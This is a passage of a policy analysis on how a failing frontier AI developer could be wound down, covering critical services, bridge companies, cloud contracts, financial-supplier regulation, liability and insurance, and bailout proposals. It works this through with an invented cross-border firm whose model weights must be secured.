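A deal to hire a company's leaders and researchers can leave the company with its legal duties but without the people who carried them out. In July 2025, Google hired the chief executive and some researchers of Windsurf, a maker of coding tools. Most of the other staff stayed, and Windsurf was lucky that another company wanted its product and bought the business three days later.

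Character.AI, a chatbot company, kept operating after Google hired its founders and licensed its technology in August 2024. Families later sued both companies over harm to teenagers who had used the chatbots. An American judge allowed claims against Google to proceed in one case, and the companies agreed to settle several of the lawsuits in January 2026. A licence deal therefore doesn't always protect the firm that hires the staff from legal claims, but this was established only through a lawsuit brought after people had been hurt.

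The danger would be greater with a frontier developer. If the rival hired everyone at Example Group who can manage the encryption keys and took a non-exclusive licence to the weights, the old parent would still have its contracts, its debts and at least its lighter duties under California's SB 53. It would also have to guard its twelve copies of the weights without the people who knew how.

A law narrower than a general merger rule could apply only when one company licenses a frontier model and also hires most of the people with access to its weights. The new employer would have to lend those people back until the old company had accounted for every copy of the weights, and part of the licence fee would go into the old company's wind-down reserve. The engineers could still change jobs, but the new employer could no longer take them and leave the old company's creditors to pay for securing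 the weights.

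## Keeping services running and deciding who pays

Even with borrowed engineers and some money in reserve, a failed developer could not keep serving all its customers. Whoever takes charge has to choose which services to continue, for whom and for how long. They then need a company to run those services and someone to pay for them.

### Choosing the services

Whether to keep a service running depends on how soon a sudden stop would seriously harm outsiders, how long users would need to switch, and whether the substitutes have enough capacity for all of them. A service is critical if the harm would begin before users could finish switching. It should then continue until they have switched, with a few extra weeks allowed for delays.

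Financial regulators ask similar questions about banks' technology suppliers. Under rules adopted by the Council of the EU (2022), regulators consider the damage a large failure would do, how many important institutions rely on the supplier, and how hard it would be to switch. British regulators consider how important the service is, how concentrated the market is, and how easily firms could find a substitute, according to PwC's *Regulators set out final rules for critical third parties*.

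Applied to three typical AI products, with rough estimates of the times, the test gives different answers:

| | Hospital referral system | Coding tool | Consumer chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious harm to others starts | Within a day | Usually never | Never, for most users |
| Time to switch | Three months, mostly for testing | Hours to a few weeks | Minutes |
| Substitutes | Several models, none tested on local patients | Several rival tools | Many |
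| Decision | Continue for four months | Two weeks' notice | A week's notice, then a month to download conversations |

A software company that loses its coding tool may miss deadlines and lose money, but it can buy another. The loss would be more serious if an automated agent built on the same tool repairs the software that runs a power grid. One model may serve both customers through the same interface, so the authorities should list uses rather than products.

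Chatbots have by far the most users but the weakest case for being kept running. Politicians may find that hard to accept, since most of those users can vote. A few people in distress may depend on a chatbot for support, so the closing notice should list other places to find help.

A critical service can also continue in a reduced form. The hospital needs the version it has tested, at roughly its current volume, but not new features. The developer can stop accepting new customers.

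Host countries are better placed than the home authority to make these lists, because an American official can't easily judge which German hospitals could cope without a model. But a health ministry that pays nothing would have a strong incentive to list all its hospitals. If each country had to pay the cost of running the model for the users it listed, its list would probably be shorter.

### A temporary bridge company

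A bridge company, a tool borrowed from bank resolution, takes over the critical parts of a failed business and leaves behind the shareholders and most of the debts. The resolution authority then sells the bridge company, or closes it once customers have moved. American law lets a bridge bank operate for two years, which the FDIC can extend to five. Silicon Valley Bank's bridge bank operated for only two weeks before First Citizens, another American bank, bought most of it.

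Example Group's bridge company would need the right to run the model, the contracts with critical customers, enough computing capacity to serve them, and a small team. The old parent would keep the training sites, most of the staff, and its creditors, who would receive whatever a buyer paid for the bridge company.

No authority appears able to do this to an AI developer, but an American bankruptcy court could get close by approving a sale to a new government-funded company. General Motors sold its main business to such a company in July 2009, about 40 days after filing for Chapter 11.

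When Silicon Valley Bank failed, some customers abroad also went unprotected. The FDIC's bridge bank protected the American deposits, and the Bank of England sold the British subsidiary to HSBC for £1, but the FDIC treated depositors at the Cayman Islands branch as ordinary creditors. An American bridge company for Example Group could likewise keep serving a clinic in Ohio and drop one in Dublin, unless its founding order required it to serve both.

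### Special administration

Britain has a separate insolvency procedure for some essential businesses, including energy suppliers, water companies and railways. A court appoints a special administrator, whose main duty is to keep the service running until another company can take it over. The government can lend the administrator money.

The energy supplier Bulb entered special administration in November 2021 with about 1.6 million customers. The administrators used government loans to keep buying energy, and a rival, Octopus Energy, took over the customers in December 2022. Official forecasters expected this to cost the public £6.5 billion, but the final cost was much lower because energy prices then fell and Octopus repaid its support.

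One important advantage of special administration for an AI developer is that nobody would have to prove to creditors that continuing to serve a hospital brought in more money than closing. But Parliament would first have to extend the procedure to AI services.

It would also work poorly for a group like Example Group. Bulb's customers, staff and supply contracts were in Britain, and any supplier could send gas through the same pipes. Example Group's UK company has researchers but no servers, no right to run the model and no cash. A special administrator would control that company but still need the American parent's help to answer any request. As with the Irish company, a licence to the model and a separate cloud contract would help if Britain required them in advance.

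### Transition contracts with cloud companies

Whoever runs the service will usually need a cloud company to keep its computers on. A transition contract, signed while the developer is healthy, commits the cloud company to continue for a fixed period, such as six months, at a set price, and to accept payment from someone other than the developer.

Lenders to power stations and toll roads often have a "step-in right", which lets them take over a contract when the company that signed it stops paying. A health ministry could have the same right over the contract for the cloud computers that run an AI model for its hospitals. If the developer stopped paying, the ministry would pay the cloud company directly each month to keep that copy of the model running, and would never need to hold the weights.

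The contract should be with the cloud company that operates the local data centre, since a local court can enforce it. It also has to cover the encryption keys and the right to use the model, or the ministry could be paying for servers it can't use. The contract couldn't override an American order to the cloud company's parent.

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, lets a cloud customer switch supplier with at most two months' notice, and the old supplier must normally complete the move within 30 days. A hospital could use this to move its records and settings, but it would get no right to the model.

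### Falling back on another model

The cheapest protection is a second model that the customer has already tested. An older model from the same developer helped in June, when the American order covered only two new models. It would be little help if the developer became insolvent, because the same company runs both.

A rival's model is a safer backup if the hospital keeps it ready. The hospital could send it one referral in twenty and have staff compare the two models' answers. That would reveal problems early and shorten the three months of testing. It would also cost money every month, so many customers won't do it unless a regulator requires it.

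The location of the second supplier matters too. A French hospital that uses models from two American companies is protected if one company fails, but not if an American order covers both. It could instead keep an open model on its own servers, which nobody abroad could switch off, though it would need chips and engineers to run it.

A failed developer's rivals may not have enough chips to serve all its customers, so authorities could ask those rivals in advance to reserve some capacity for critical users. Coding tools and chatbots would be restored later.

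### Critical suppliers to banks

Banking is the only industry where regulators already supervise technology suppliers for this kind of risk. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) lets the EU's three financial supervisors designate a supplier as critical. They named the first critical suppliers on 18 November 2025, after collecting financial firms' registers of their technology contracts, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025).

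The list has 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. On 2 December 2026 it still had no specialist AI company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, according to CNA's *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said AI companies were interested in joining and would probably meet the criteria in future. Patricia Dunne of Ireland's central bank expected one to be on the list "sooner rather than later".

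Several of DORA's rules suit a group that spans countries. Supervisors apply the criteria for designating a critical supplier to the group as a whole, and the group must choose one company as its contact. Supervisors also count banks that rely on a supplier indirectly, so a bank that uses Claude through Amazon's cloud could count towards Anthropic's designation. Financial firms can use a critical supplier based outside the EU only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of being designated.

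DORA also requires banks' contracts for critical functions to include a transition period during which the supplier keeps providing the service. Contracts must also cover access to data if the supplier becomes insolvent. These terms would help a bank leave a failing developer in an orderly way, as long as someone kept paying for the computers.

The supervisors' own powers are weaker. They can inspect a supplier and recommend changes. If it withholds information, obstructs an inspection or fails to report on what it has done, they can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover each day for up to six months. For a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion, the maximum is about $1.4 million a day, or $250 million over six months. They cannot fine a supplier this way for rejecting a recommendation. National supervisors can, as a last resort, make banks stop using the supplier,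 but that would be the wrong tool in a wind-down.

The new subsidiary may also be little more than an office, since DORA lets the supplier keep its computers elsewhere. Clancy and Pielichata report in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (2026) that regulators' control over cloud companies could remain limited even though the list names some EU subsidiaries.

Britain's critical third parties regime began with four companies on 13 July 2026. They are the European or British arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, according to the FCA's *Critical third parties strengthening UK financial services*. None was designated as an AI developer, although Google and Microsoft also make models. In January, a committee of MPs had called on the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces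 List of First Critical Third Parties*. Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026) reports that, after the July announcement, the committee said the government might need to consider specific AI firms as banks use more AI.

The British rules come closer to wind-down planning than DORA does. According to Celent's *Operational Resilience*, a critical supplier must have measures for ending a service in an orderly and timely way. It must also map the resources behind its services within 12 months of being designated. For an AI developer, that map could include the copies of the weights that British banks depend on.

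Three of the four suppliers that Britain has designated as critical are registered in Ireland or Luxembourg, so its regulators already depend on people outside their territory. Every critical supplier must give the regulators a British address for receiving legal documents, according to A&O Shearman's *UK Regulators Finalize Rules on Critical Third Parties*. In January 2026, British and EU regulators signed a memorandum on overseeing these suppliers together, as Insurance Journal reported in *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026). Neither arrangement would let the British regulators operate a server abroad, such as one in Texas.

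The larger gap is that both regimes protect only the financial sector. The British one covers only the important services that a supplier provides to that sector, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. If regulators designated Example Group, its bank customers would have an orderly exit, but its hospital customers would gain no new rights.

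### Who loses money first

Lenders take the proceeds of their collateral, suppliers and other ordinary creditors share what is left, and shareholders lose their money. Under American law, an individual who has paid in advance for a service for personal use ranks ahead of ordinary creditors for up to $3,800, which would cover almost any chatbot subscription. A hospital that had prepaid for a year would not have this priority.

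People injured by the model generally rank with the ordinary creditors. Suppose Example Group's parent has $3.0 billion left, made up of its unpledged cash and the proceeds from selling the model, and owes ordinary creditors $8.0 billion. Before wind-down costs, those creditors would get about 38 cents per dollar. Now suppose the model has helped someone attack a power grid, and a court awards the victims $20 billion. Claims would rise to $28 billion, and suppliers and victims alike would get about 11 cents per dollar. The victims would receive $2.1 billion and bear the other $17.9 billion themselves.

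### Insurance and the $20 billion test

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asked which developers could survive a sudden liability of $20 billion. That figure is roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for a single company, not a forecast of damage. Trout works for a company that insures AI products, though it did not fund the paper.

Trout concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could absorb the loss. Start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not, because most of their value was in software and staff, which are hard to sell or keep after a default. Anthropic and OpenAI might survive if investors put in more money, but they might equally withdraw it.

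The two largest start-ups have grown so much since then that the answer has changed for them:

| Developer | Value in Trout's paper | Later figures | Would $20bn bankrupt it now? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | $300bn | About $850bn in March 2026; more than $130bn on its balance sheet | Probably not |
| Anthropic | About $60bn | Above $2tn when trading opened in November 2026; $131.8bn in cash and short-term investments | Probably not |
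| xAI | $80bn | Part of the rocket company SpaceX since February 2026 | Only if SpaceX refused to pay |
| Mistral | About $6bn | €11.7bn in September 2025 | Probably |

A developer's ability to pay after a disaster depends more on its cash than on its share price, because its shares would fall. If OpenAI's balance sheet is mostly cash, a $20 billion payment would leave it enough for about two and a half years at its current rate of spending. Because of limited liability, SpaceX would not automatically owe the debts of its subsidiary xAI.

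Anthropic still could not pay for a larger disaster and meet its other commitments. Hurricane Katrina caused an estimated $125 billion of damage, and a judgment of that size would leave the company with about $7 billion to meet $69.8 billion of commitments due within twelve months.

Insurance would cover less of the gap than the $20 billion figure suggests. Trout expects existing policies to cover most small accidents, but says they almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, so Example Group's insurance might not cover the power grid victims. Policies also limit the payment for any single claim.

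Closing the company can also leave later claims uninsured, because many liability policies pay only for claims made while the policy is in force. If a thief copied the weights during the wind-down and used them two years later, the policy would probably have lapsed. The wind-down team would have to buy "tail" cover for later claims and should check that it applies to victims in other countries.

Trout wants governments to require developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through one mutual insurer that the developers own together. The model is the American nuclear industry, where, after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, operators set up a body to inspect one another's plants and a mutual insurer that uses the results to set premiums. An AI mutual could demand a current list of weights and a tested shutdown plan before selling a policy.

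Trout thinks that competition, and the damage one company's accident does to the reputation of all the others, do more to explain why developers take too little care than their inability to pay for the harm they cause. On this view, requiring OpenAI or xAI to hold an extra $20 billion in cash would probably not change how their chief executives behave. That seems right, and it weakens the case for using insurance to make developers careful, but not the case for having money ready to compensate victims.

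### Making other developers pay

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that the rest of the industry cover catastrophic damage that one developer can't pay for. Each company's share would depend on its risk, measured by factors such as its computing power, model size and AI revenue. American states use a similar system when an insurance company fails.

Companies that might have to pay for a rival's accident would have a reason to watch that rival. They might share safety tools or agree on common audits. But the rival might take more risks because others share the cost. Friedman's simplest answer is to make the others pay only after the responsible company has run out of money. The government could also set a fixed threshold, or treat the payment as a loan to that company.

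Since 1975, American nuclear operators have had to contribute to one another's excess losses after an accident, much as Friedman proposes. But according to Trout, they built an effective system for policing each other only after Three Mile Island, when they also began paying premiums in advance. The possibility of having to pay later seems to have been a weak incentive, which gives some reason to doubt Friedman's proposal.

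It is also unclear how one country would collect from developers in another. Suppose Example Group causes $20 billion of damage and can pay $3 billion. Four other developers owe the remaining $17 billion:

| Developer | Share | Owes | Owes if the foreign developers refuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American A | 50% | $8.5bn | $10.6bn |
| American B | 30% | $5.1bn | $6.4bn |
| French | 10% | $1.7bn | Nothing |
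| Chinese | 10% | $1.7bn | Nothing |

The victims would be $3.4 billion short unless the American developers made up the difference. Those developers would then be paying for foreign competitors' risks, which would give them a reason to move their own headquarters. The United States could demand a deposit from every developer that sells to Americans. That wouldn't work for a developer with no American customers, and it would work less well if other countries demanded deposits for the same risk.

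A treaty could share the cost more fairly. Under the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage, in force since 2015, member states contribute to an international fund after a serious accident. Half of the fund is reserved for victims outside the country where the accident happened. An AI treaty could copy that rule, which would matter to countries that use frontier models but have no developer of their own. However, China and France, which have two of the largest nuclear industries, have not joined the nuclear treaty.

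### The argument over a rescue

In November 2025, Sarah Friar suggested a government "backstop", a guarantee to help finance the industry's chips. She said later that day that OpenAI was not seeking one, and Sam Altman wrote that taxpayers should not rescue companies from bad decisions. David Sacks argued that other developers would take the place of any that failed.

A government loan guarantee can cost taxpayers as much as a rescue. If the government guarantees a $10 billion loan for chips, the lender charges less interest because it expects to get its money back. If the developer then defaults, taxpayers owe the lender whatever the sale of the chips doesn't cover. Nobody has to vote for a bailout, because the government has already promised to pay.

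There are serious arguments for supporting a failing developer. Armies, laboratories and hospitals may come to rely on a few developers, and a government may not want a rival state to lead the field. Friedman adds that it could be better to keep the company running if it is close to an important safety discovery, or if its staff and assets might otherwise go to a less careful company or a foreign adversary.

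This supports protecting the company's useful parts more than its investors. A bridge company could keep the safety team and the weights together while the shareholders lost everything. The argument for rescuing the whole company is strongest if its collapse would cause other developers and their suppliers to fail at the same time, because there might then be no solvent buyer or spare capacity.

### Public ownership and its critics

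US Senator Bernie Sanders's 2026 bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would give the public a stake in AI companies in advance. Companies with more than $200 million of revenue from AI services, data centres, computing equipment or advanced robotics would have to issue new shares until a federal fund owned 50% of them. A seven-member commission would vote the shares and appoint directors. The bill quotes OpenAI and Anthropic proposals for public wealth funds, though the quoted passages do not endorse a 50% stake.

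Each year, Congress could spend up to 5% of the fund's value on payments and services for people in the United States. If Anthropic were worth $2 trillion, the fund's half would be worth $1 trillion, and 5% of that would be $50 billion, or nearly $150 per American. The source of the cash is less clear, because the bill does not allow payments that would require the fund to sell its shares, and a company with high computing costs may pay no dividends.

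The bill forbids using the fund to rescue an insolvent AI company, so if one failed, the public would lose its stake along with the other shareholders. Public ownership might also make a shutdown harder, because a government that owned half of a developer would lose billions by ordering it to stop. Foreign governments would probably treat the company as an arm of the American state and review its purchases more strictly.

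In *After the AI Crash*, a paper for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, Ramzanali (2026) argues that Congress should not bail out AI companies, their technology partners or their lenders, and that any relief should come with a benefit for the public, such as company shares. Ramzanali also proposes that the government turn abandoned data centres into a public cloud and continue AI research that companies have stopped funding.

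Ramzanali compares trillions of dollars of planned investment with 2025 revenues of $13 billion at OpenAI and $4 billion at Anthropic. That comparison is out of date, because the two companies took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026. J.P. Morgan's analysts, whom Ramzanali cites, thought the industry would need $650 billion a year to justify the spending, which is still far above what it earns now. Like Leicht, Ramzanali warns that trouble at one company could spread to others, in Ramzanali's account through the stakes that AI, cloud and chip companies own in one another.

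A public cloud would preserve the computers, but a hospital that relies on an AI service also needs the model. The government would have to buy or license the model's weights separately, and lenders might own the chips. The plan would work better for keeping critical services running if Congress combined it with a bridge company.

*The Won't Get Fooled Again Act*, a proposal from the think tank New Consensus, would convert failed AI providers that the economy depends on into public research utilities. Levies on the industry would pay for this. The government would pay for equipment and proven intellectual property but not for hoped-for growth, and would keep the technology away from foreign adversaries and domestic monopolists.

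Of these proposals, only this one takes over the failed developer itself, so it would do the most to keep services running. The proposal's prediction that models would stop improving much has proved wrong, but the plan doesn't depend on it. The levy is a bigger weakness, because a crash that ruined one developer would probably leave the others short of cash. The government might have to lend the money first and recover it through the levy over several years. The government would also have to price "proven" weights that lose value every month.

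The AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* argues that a bailout has already begun. It counts as evidence tax credits, help with foreign sales, direct investment in AI companies, and a $1 billion federal loan to restart a nuclear plant that will supply Microsoft. But it defines a bailout as preventing a company or industry from collapsing, and most of these measures look more like promotion of an industry that was growing anyway. The support could still make a later rescue more likely, since the government would have more of its own money to protect. Sherer's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, written for the Open Markets Institute, urges officials to prepare now to resist demands for a rescue.

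All of these proposals are American, and they offer little to users elsewhere:

| Proposal | Who bears the loss | Users it would protect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loan guarantees | American taxpayers, in place of lenders | Users everywhere, while the developer survives |
| Sanders's fund | Shareholders, including the American public | None; payments go to people in the United States |
| Ramzanali's public cloud | Shareholders and lenders; the government pays for the data centres | Mainly American researchers and public bodies |
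| New Consensus' utilities | Shareholders, then the rest of the industry | Mainly Americans; foreign customers only if the utility kept them |
| AI Now and Sherer | Shareholders and lenders | Taxpayers rather than users |

### Paying for users abroad

Countries without a frontier developer could offer to pay for their own critical users. Suppose Example Group's critical services cost $60 million a month for six months, with this invented split:

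| Place | Six-month computing bill | Unpledged cash in the local company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | $180m | $1.0bn |
| EU | $90m | $0.9bn |
| UK | $36m | None |
| Singapore and the rest of Asia | $54m | $0.6bn |

The Irish company has enough money for all the European users, but its liquidator works for its creditors and couldn't simply give the money to German hospitals. Britain would have to get its $36 million from public funds or from the hospitals. If it also paid a tenth of the $902 million for staff, security and advisers, its bill would be about $126 million. A government could afford that, and it might well be cheaper than replacing the service overnight.

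Canada and Ontario helped fund the rescue of General Motors in 2009, and in return received about 12% of the new company and a commitment to keep part of its production in Canada. Similarly, Britain could agree with the United States to pay its share in return for a promise that an American bridge company would serve British hospitals on the same terms as American ones. The agreement would also need to include any export licence required for the weights, since otherwise the model could be legally unavailable in Britain even after it had paid.

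## A cross-border wind-down worked through

Example Group, the invented developer with a Delaware parent and subsidiaries in Ireland, the UK and Singapore, fails on 1 September 2027. This example applies the law as of December 2026 to made-up dates, prices and decisions.

| Dates | Decision | Who makes it | Evidence needed | Fallback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 March to 24 August 2027 | Prepare to close while still looking for money | The parent's board | A cash forecast for each company; a list of copies that matches the storage bills | File early, while there is still cash to pay for a closure |
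| 25 to 31 August | Agree who leads; lock the weights | The authorities, by agreement; the board, for the weights | Written confirmation from each site, and a test copy that fails | Disconnect any site that doesn't confirm |
| 1 September | File, stop paying old debts, keep services on | The board files; a Delaware judge approves payments | A budget and a list of critical users | Serve only critical users |
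| September to February 2028 | Hand over customers; choose a buyer | The judge approves the sale; governments can block it | Tests of each critical user's replacement; an inspection of the buyer's security | The backup bidder, then custody |
| March to May 2028 | Transfer, store or delete each copy; close the companies | The judge, for the parent; local courts and liquidators, for the subsidiaries | A visit to every site | Destroy the keys to any missing copy and keep some guards |

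### Six months of warning

On 1 March a lender tells the parent that it won't renew a large loan due on 1 September. The parent has no legal duty to tell an AI regulator, but the board volunteers the news because it wants governments' help. It also agrees in writing that officials in the countries involved may share its confidential information.

The company and the authorities then update the map. The security team lists four copies of the weights, but the cloud companies' storage bills show twelve. The update takes most of March, which would be far too long in a sudden failure. The Single Resolution Board, which deals with failing banks in the euro area, has seen the same problem. According to its *Resolvability of Banking Union banks* (2026), collecting valuation data only on request proved inadequate under stress, so banks must now keep a permanent store of it.

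Six months may also be optimistic. In September 2025 Ofgem, the British energy regulator, gave a small supplier called Tomato Energy three months to correct breaches of its rules. The company entered administration on 5 November, before that period ended.

By August, the parent has signed four sets of contracts:

- The cloud companies will keep serving the model for six months and lock or erase copies on instruction.
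- The engineers who control the encryption keys will get a bonus if they stay to the end.
- The Irish and Singapore companies will lend the parent their $1.5 billion, with first claim on the money from selling the model.
- The owner of the training site in the Emirates will admit an inspector even if the parent owes rent.

Governments can prepare too. Britain hired the consultancy FTI to advise on a possible special administration of Thames Water while the utility's creditors were still negotiating a rescue, according to Bloomberg's *UK Lines Up Thames Water Administrator in Case of Collapse* (2025), which relied on an anonymous source. A similar leak about Example Group could drive away customers and engineers, so the authorities should limit who knows about such appointments.

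In June the parent opens an online data room for possible buyers. In a 2025 speech, *Resolution Readiness and Lessons Learned from Recent Large Bank Failures*, Travis Hill, then acting chairman of the FDIC, described what bidders for failed banks want. Nearly all the institutions the agency consulted stressed the value of complete, well-organised data rooms, and many found very short timetables a serious obstacle. Example Group's data room contains accounts, contracts and test results, but not the weights or the design of the systems that protect them.

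By late August the board has chosen the American data company's $2.0 billion offer, with the rival developer's $1.5 billion as a backup.

### The last week

The last possible lender withdraws on 25 August. Officials from the United States, the EU, Britain, Singapore and the Emirates make a non-binding agreement that the US Commerce Department will lead on the weights and the European Commission will relay decisions to EU governments. Commerce can require a licence before the weights leave the United States, but it has no evident power to make the parent lock a copy in Texas, so the board orders this itself.

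Over the weekend of 28 August, the security team changes the keys and blocks copying at all twelve sites. Eight copies keep answering customers. At each site, someone tries to copy a file and confirms that the system blocks it. If a cloud site hasn't confirmed this by Tuesday, the team will move its customers to another copy before disconnecting the site.

The team also replaces the list of essential engineers it made in March, because several have left. Hill argued similarly that, for banks, being able to produce an accurate list at the time of failure is worth more than the list in a plan. Meanwhile, lawyers draft notices to staff, customers and courts. Health ministries get theirs on Tuesday evening, after the lock is in place.

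### Day one

The parent files under Chapter 11 on Wednesday morning and stops paying its old debts. It asks the judge for permission to pay staff, guards and cloud companies for new work, to borrow from its subsidiaries, and to seal the list of locations. The Singapore company files in Delaware too. The UK company has no cash, so its directors put it into administration. The administrator keeps the researchers on for as long as the parent pays for them. The Irish company stays out of the American case.

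The judge's approval is the weakest legal step in the plan, because the parent's creditors have good reason to object. If the model's price halves every six months, the data company's offer will be worth $1.0 billion by March. A parent that stopped serving customers on day one could keep its own $1.0 billion and add the sale money. Its ordinary creditors, who are owed $8.0 billion, would then get up to 25 cents on the dollar, before the cost of guards and advisers. Under the nine-month plan they get nothing, because the parent spends its cash and the sale money goes to the subsidiaries that lent to it.

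The cloud companies, which would probably dominate the creditors' committee, might still support the plan because most of its budget pays for computing. Other suppliers would not have that reason to support it. The parent could argue that an orderly handover reduces customers' claims for damages, but it would struggle to show that the handover saves as much as it costs. If the judge rejected the plan, the parent would have to serve only critical users, with health ministries paying for the service.

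### Handing over and selling

In the main case, the judge approves. The computing bill falls as budgeted, and customers' payments cover the reserve's $0.5 billion shortfall. The group has about $0.6 billion left at the end of December and $0.3 billion at the end of February. The cloud companies shut down copies as customers leave, so four of the eight serving copies are still running at the end of December and none after February.

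A hospital counts as moved only when its replacement has passed tests on local patients. The hospitals should finish moving by the end of December, and any that fall behind get two more months. If the parent stopped paying for a copy that a hospital still needed, the health ministry could use its step-in right.

On 20 September, the data company asks Britain to approve its purchase of the UK company, and the review could last until mid-February. Hill prefers to sell a failed bank over a weekend, because a temporary bridge bank loses value like a "melting ice cube". Example Group can't sell that quickly to a buyer that needs government approval, so the review of the rival's backup offer runs at the same time.

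### The last three months

Britain clears the purchase, and the data company pays $1.0 billion on 1 March 2028. An inspector has already checked its data centre. Staff hand over one of the two backup drives, which avoids making a new copy. They seal the other in a vault as evidence for lawsuits, as the sale contract allows. They then erase the remaining ten copies, two at the training sites and eight at the cloud companies, and an inspector visits every location.

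The last staff leave on 31 May. The companies may remain legal entities for years while courts settle claims, as happened with Lehman Brothers. If the inspector couldn't account for a copy, the budget would not cover guards after May.

### Three departures from the plan

Each row below changes only one part of the plan. The shortfalls are shown before subtracting customers' payments, which total $0.5 billion in the main case.

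| Case | Shortfall | End date | Weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main case | $0.5bn | 31 May 2028 | One copy sold, one stored, ten deleted |
| Ireland and Singapore ring-fence cash | $2.0bn | Money runs out around 23 October 2027 | Most copies still exist when the guards' pay stops |
| An export order bars foreign engineers for a month | $1.1bn | 30 June 2028 | Fewer people can steal the weights, but fewer can lock or erase them |
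| Britain vetoes the preferred buyer | $1.3bn | 31 July 2028 | Four serving copies run for two months longer than planned |

The Irish company's creditors would probably want it to keep its cash. They are owed $1.2 billion, so its $0.9 billion would pay them 75 cents on the dollar. If the company lends the money to the parent, it gets back only $0.6 billion in the main case, because the $1.0 billion sale repays two-thirds of the subsidiaries' loans. Its creditors would then get 50 cents on the dollar. An Irish liquidator could challenge the loan contract, and a Singapore creditor could ask a local court to stop the other loan.

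The parent would have to react to ring-fencing immediately. If it limited its service to critical users on 1 September, it would be about $300 million short. The EU, Britain and Singapore could reduce that shortfall to roughly $80 million by paying the computing bills for critical users in their own regions. If the parent waited until 1 October in the hope of getting the ring-fenced money, the shortfall would be about $700 million before any government help.

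In the second departure, Commerce issues an order on 1 October that bars foreign nationals from working on the model. British engineers have been moving many of the customers, so the handover stops for a month while Americans learn their work. The delay adds $500 million for computing and about $100 million for staff, security and advisers. If Commerce exempted the engineers after two weeks, as it did for some work by Anthropic's foreign staff in June 2026, the extra cost would fall to about $300 million. The parent could reduce it further by training an American deputy in the spring for each essential foreign engineer.

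### What a veto in month four costs

On 10 December, Britain blocks the data company from buying the UK company. The data company withdraws, and the parent turns to the rival's backup offer. Competition authorities have been studying that offer since September but need until late April to clear it.

The engineers who were moving customers now have to help the rival test the model and prepare for a security inspection. Similar competing demands on staff arose in November 2025, when 38 clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets, rehearsed the failure of the same large member at once. Several clearing houses needed the same experienced traders at the same time, according to the Bank of England's *2025 CCP Global International Default Simulation* (2026). Some firms neglected transferring clients because compulsory auctions took priority.

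The delay costs more if Example Group's handover stops completely for two months, because the computing bill then stays at December's $300 million. It costs less if other customers leave on time and only critical users stay for the extra two months.

| Cost of two more months | Everyone left waits | Only critical users wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing | $600m | $120m |
| Staff, at $48m a month | $96m | $96m |
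| Security, at $30m a month | $60m | $60m |
| Advisers, at about $22m a month | $44m | $44m |
| Extra spending | $800m | $320m |
| Lower sale price | $400m | $400m |
| Total | $1.2bn | $0.7bn |

The sale price falls from the $1.0 billion the data company would have paid in March to the $0.6 billion the rival's offer is worth by May.

If everyone waits, the group runs out of cash at the end of February. It needs about $0.5 billion for March and April, before the rival pays, and another $0.3 billion to finish the wind-down. The whole sale price wouldn't cover this, so the Irish and Singapore companies would recover nothing from their loans. So after a veto, the parent should keep the original leaving dates for all except its critical users, even if the sale takes longer.

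A government could lend the $0.5 billion, but it would want to be repaid before the subsidiaries are. Latham & Watkins' *Pouring Oil on Troubled Waters* explains that Britain's rules for failed water companies already put the government's loans ahead of the ordinary expenses of a special administration, including the administrator's pay. In Delaware, the government would have to persuade the judge to give its loan priority.

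The departures could also happen at once. Ireland and Singapore would be more likely to keep their cash after an American order barred foreign engineers. Together, all three would leave the group about $3.4 billion short, more than the original cost of the wind-down.

### Rehearsing the timetable

A nine-month closure is too long to rehearse in real time. Bank authorities shorten their exercises by skipping the waiting periods and supplying the results of any step they aren't testing. Past exercises lasted between two hours and five days, according to the European Banking Authority's *Handbook on simulation exercises for resolution authorities* (2025). Preparing one takes one to six months, so Example Group would have to start preparing before its lender refuses to renew.

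The EBA's *Handbook on SimEx* (2025) includes a two-hour exercise that follows a bank's failure from the first notice to the decision to resolve it. Participants say what they would do at each step and how long it would really take, and an observer from the audit team checks whether the procedure allows enough time. Example Group could rehearse its last week in the same way. If a cloud company said it needed ten days to lock a copy, the plan to do it over a weekend would not work.

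The EBA's two-hour example assumes that credible buyers exist and that the purchaser will cover all funding needs, so it tests the order of decisions more than the funding. To make an exercise harder, the EBA suggests adding surprises, such as a worse valuation partway through or the withdrawal of every interested buyer. For an AI developer, the surprises would be ring-fencing, an export order and a veto. The organisers shouldn't shorten the talks between governments too much, because meetings between authorities in past exercises ran disproportionately long for the time available.

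The clearing houses' exercise also shows that a rehearsal can be too easy. Most clearing houses used live market prices instead of crisis prices, and some simulated only a few clients wanting to move. Participants said identity checks would make it hard to accept unfamiliar clients in time, and some suggested practising a failed auction. An AI exercise should include hundreds of hospitals looking for a new supplier in the same week.

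Small drills are a useful way to test the records. In 2025 the SRB had banks produce a detailed report of their available cash on five consecutive business days. It planned 214 tests at 78 banks for 2026, mostly practical simulations. Example Group could run a similar drill, reporting each day the unpledged cash in each company and the location of each copy.

The SRB has also worked with American and British partners to simulate the failure of a bank that operates in several countries. Only a handful of people had seen the script, according to the SRB's *A giant bankruptcy "dry run" to assess Europe's banking crisis management*. Such secrecy is a good way to test whether officials can react to something they haven't prepared for. In *From resolution planning to operational crisis readiness in the Banking Union*, the SRB argues that these exercises reveal problems that planning misses, though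 it is not neutral about their value because it runs them.

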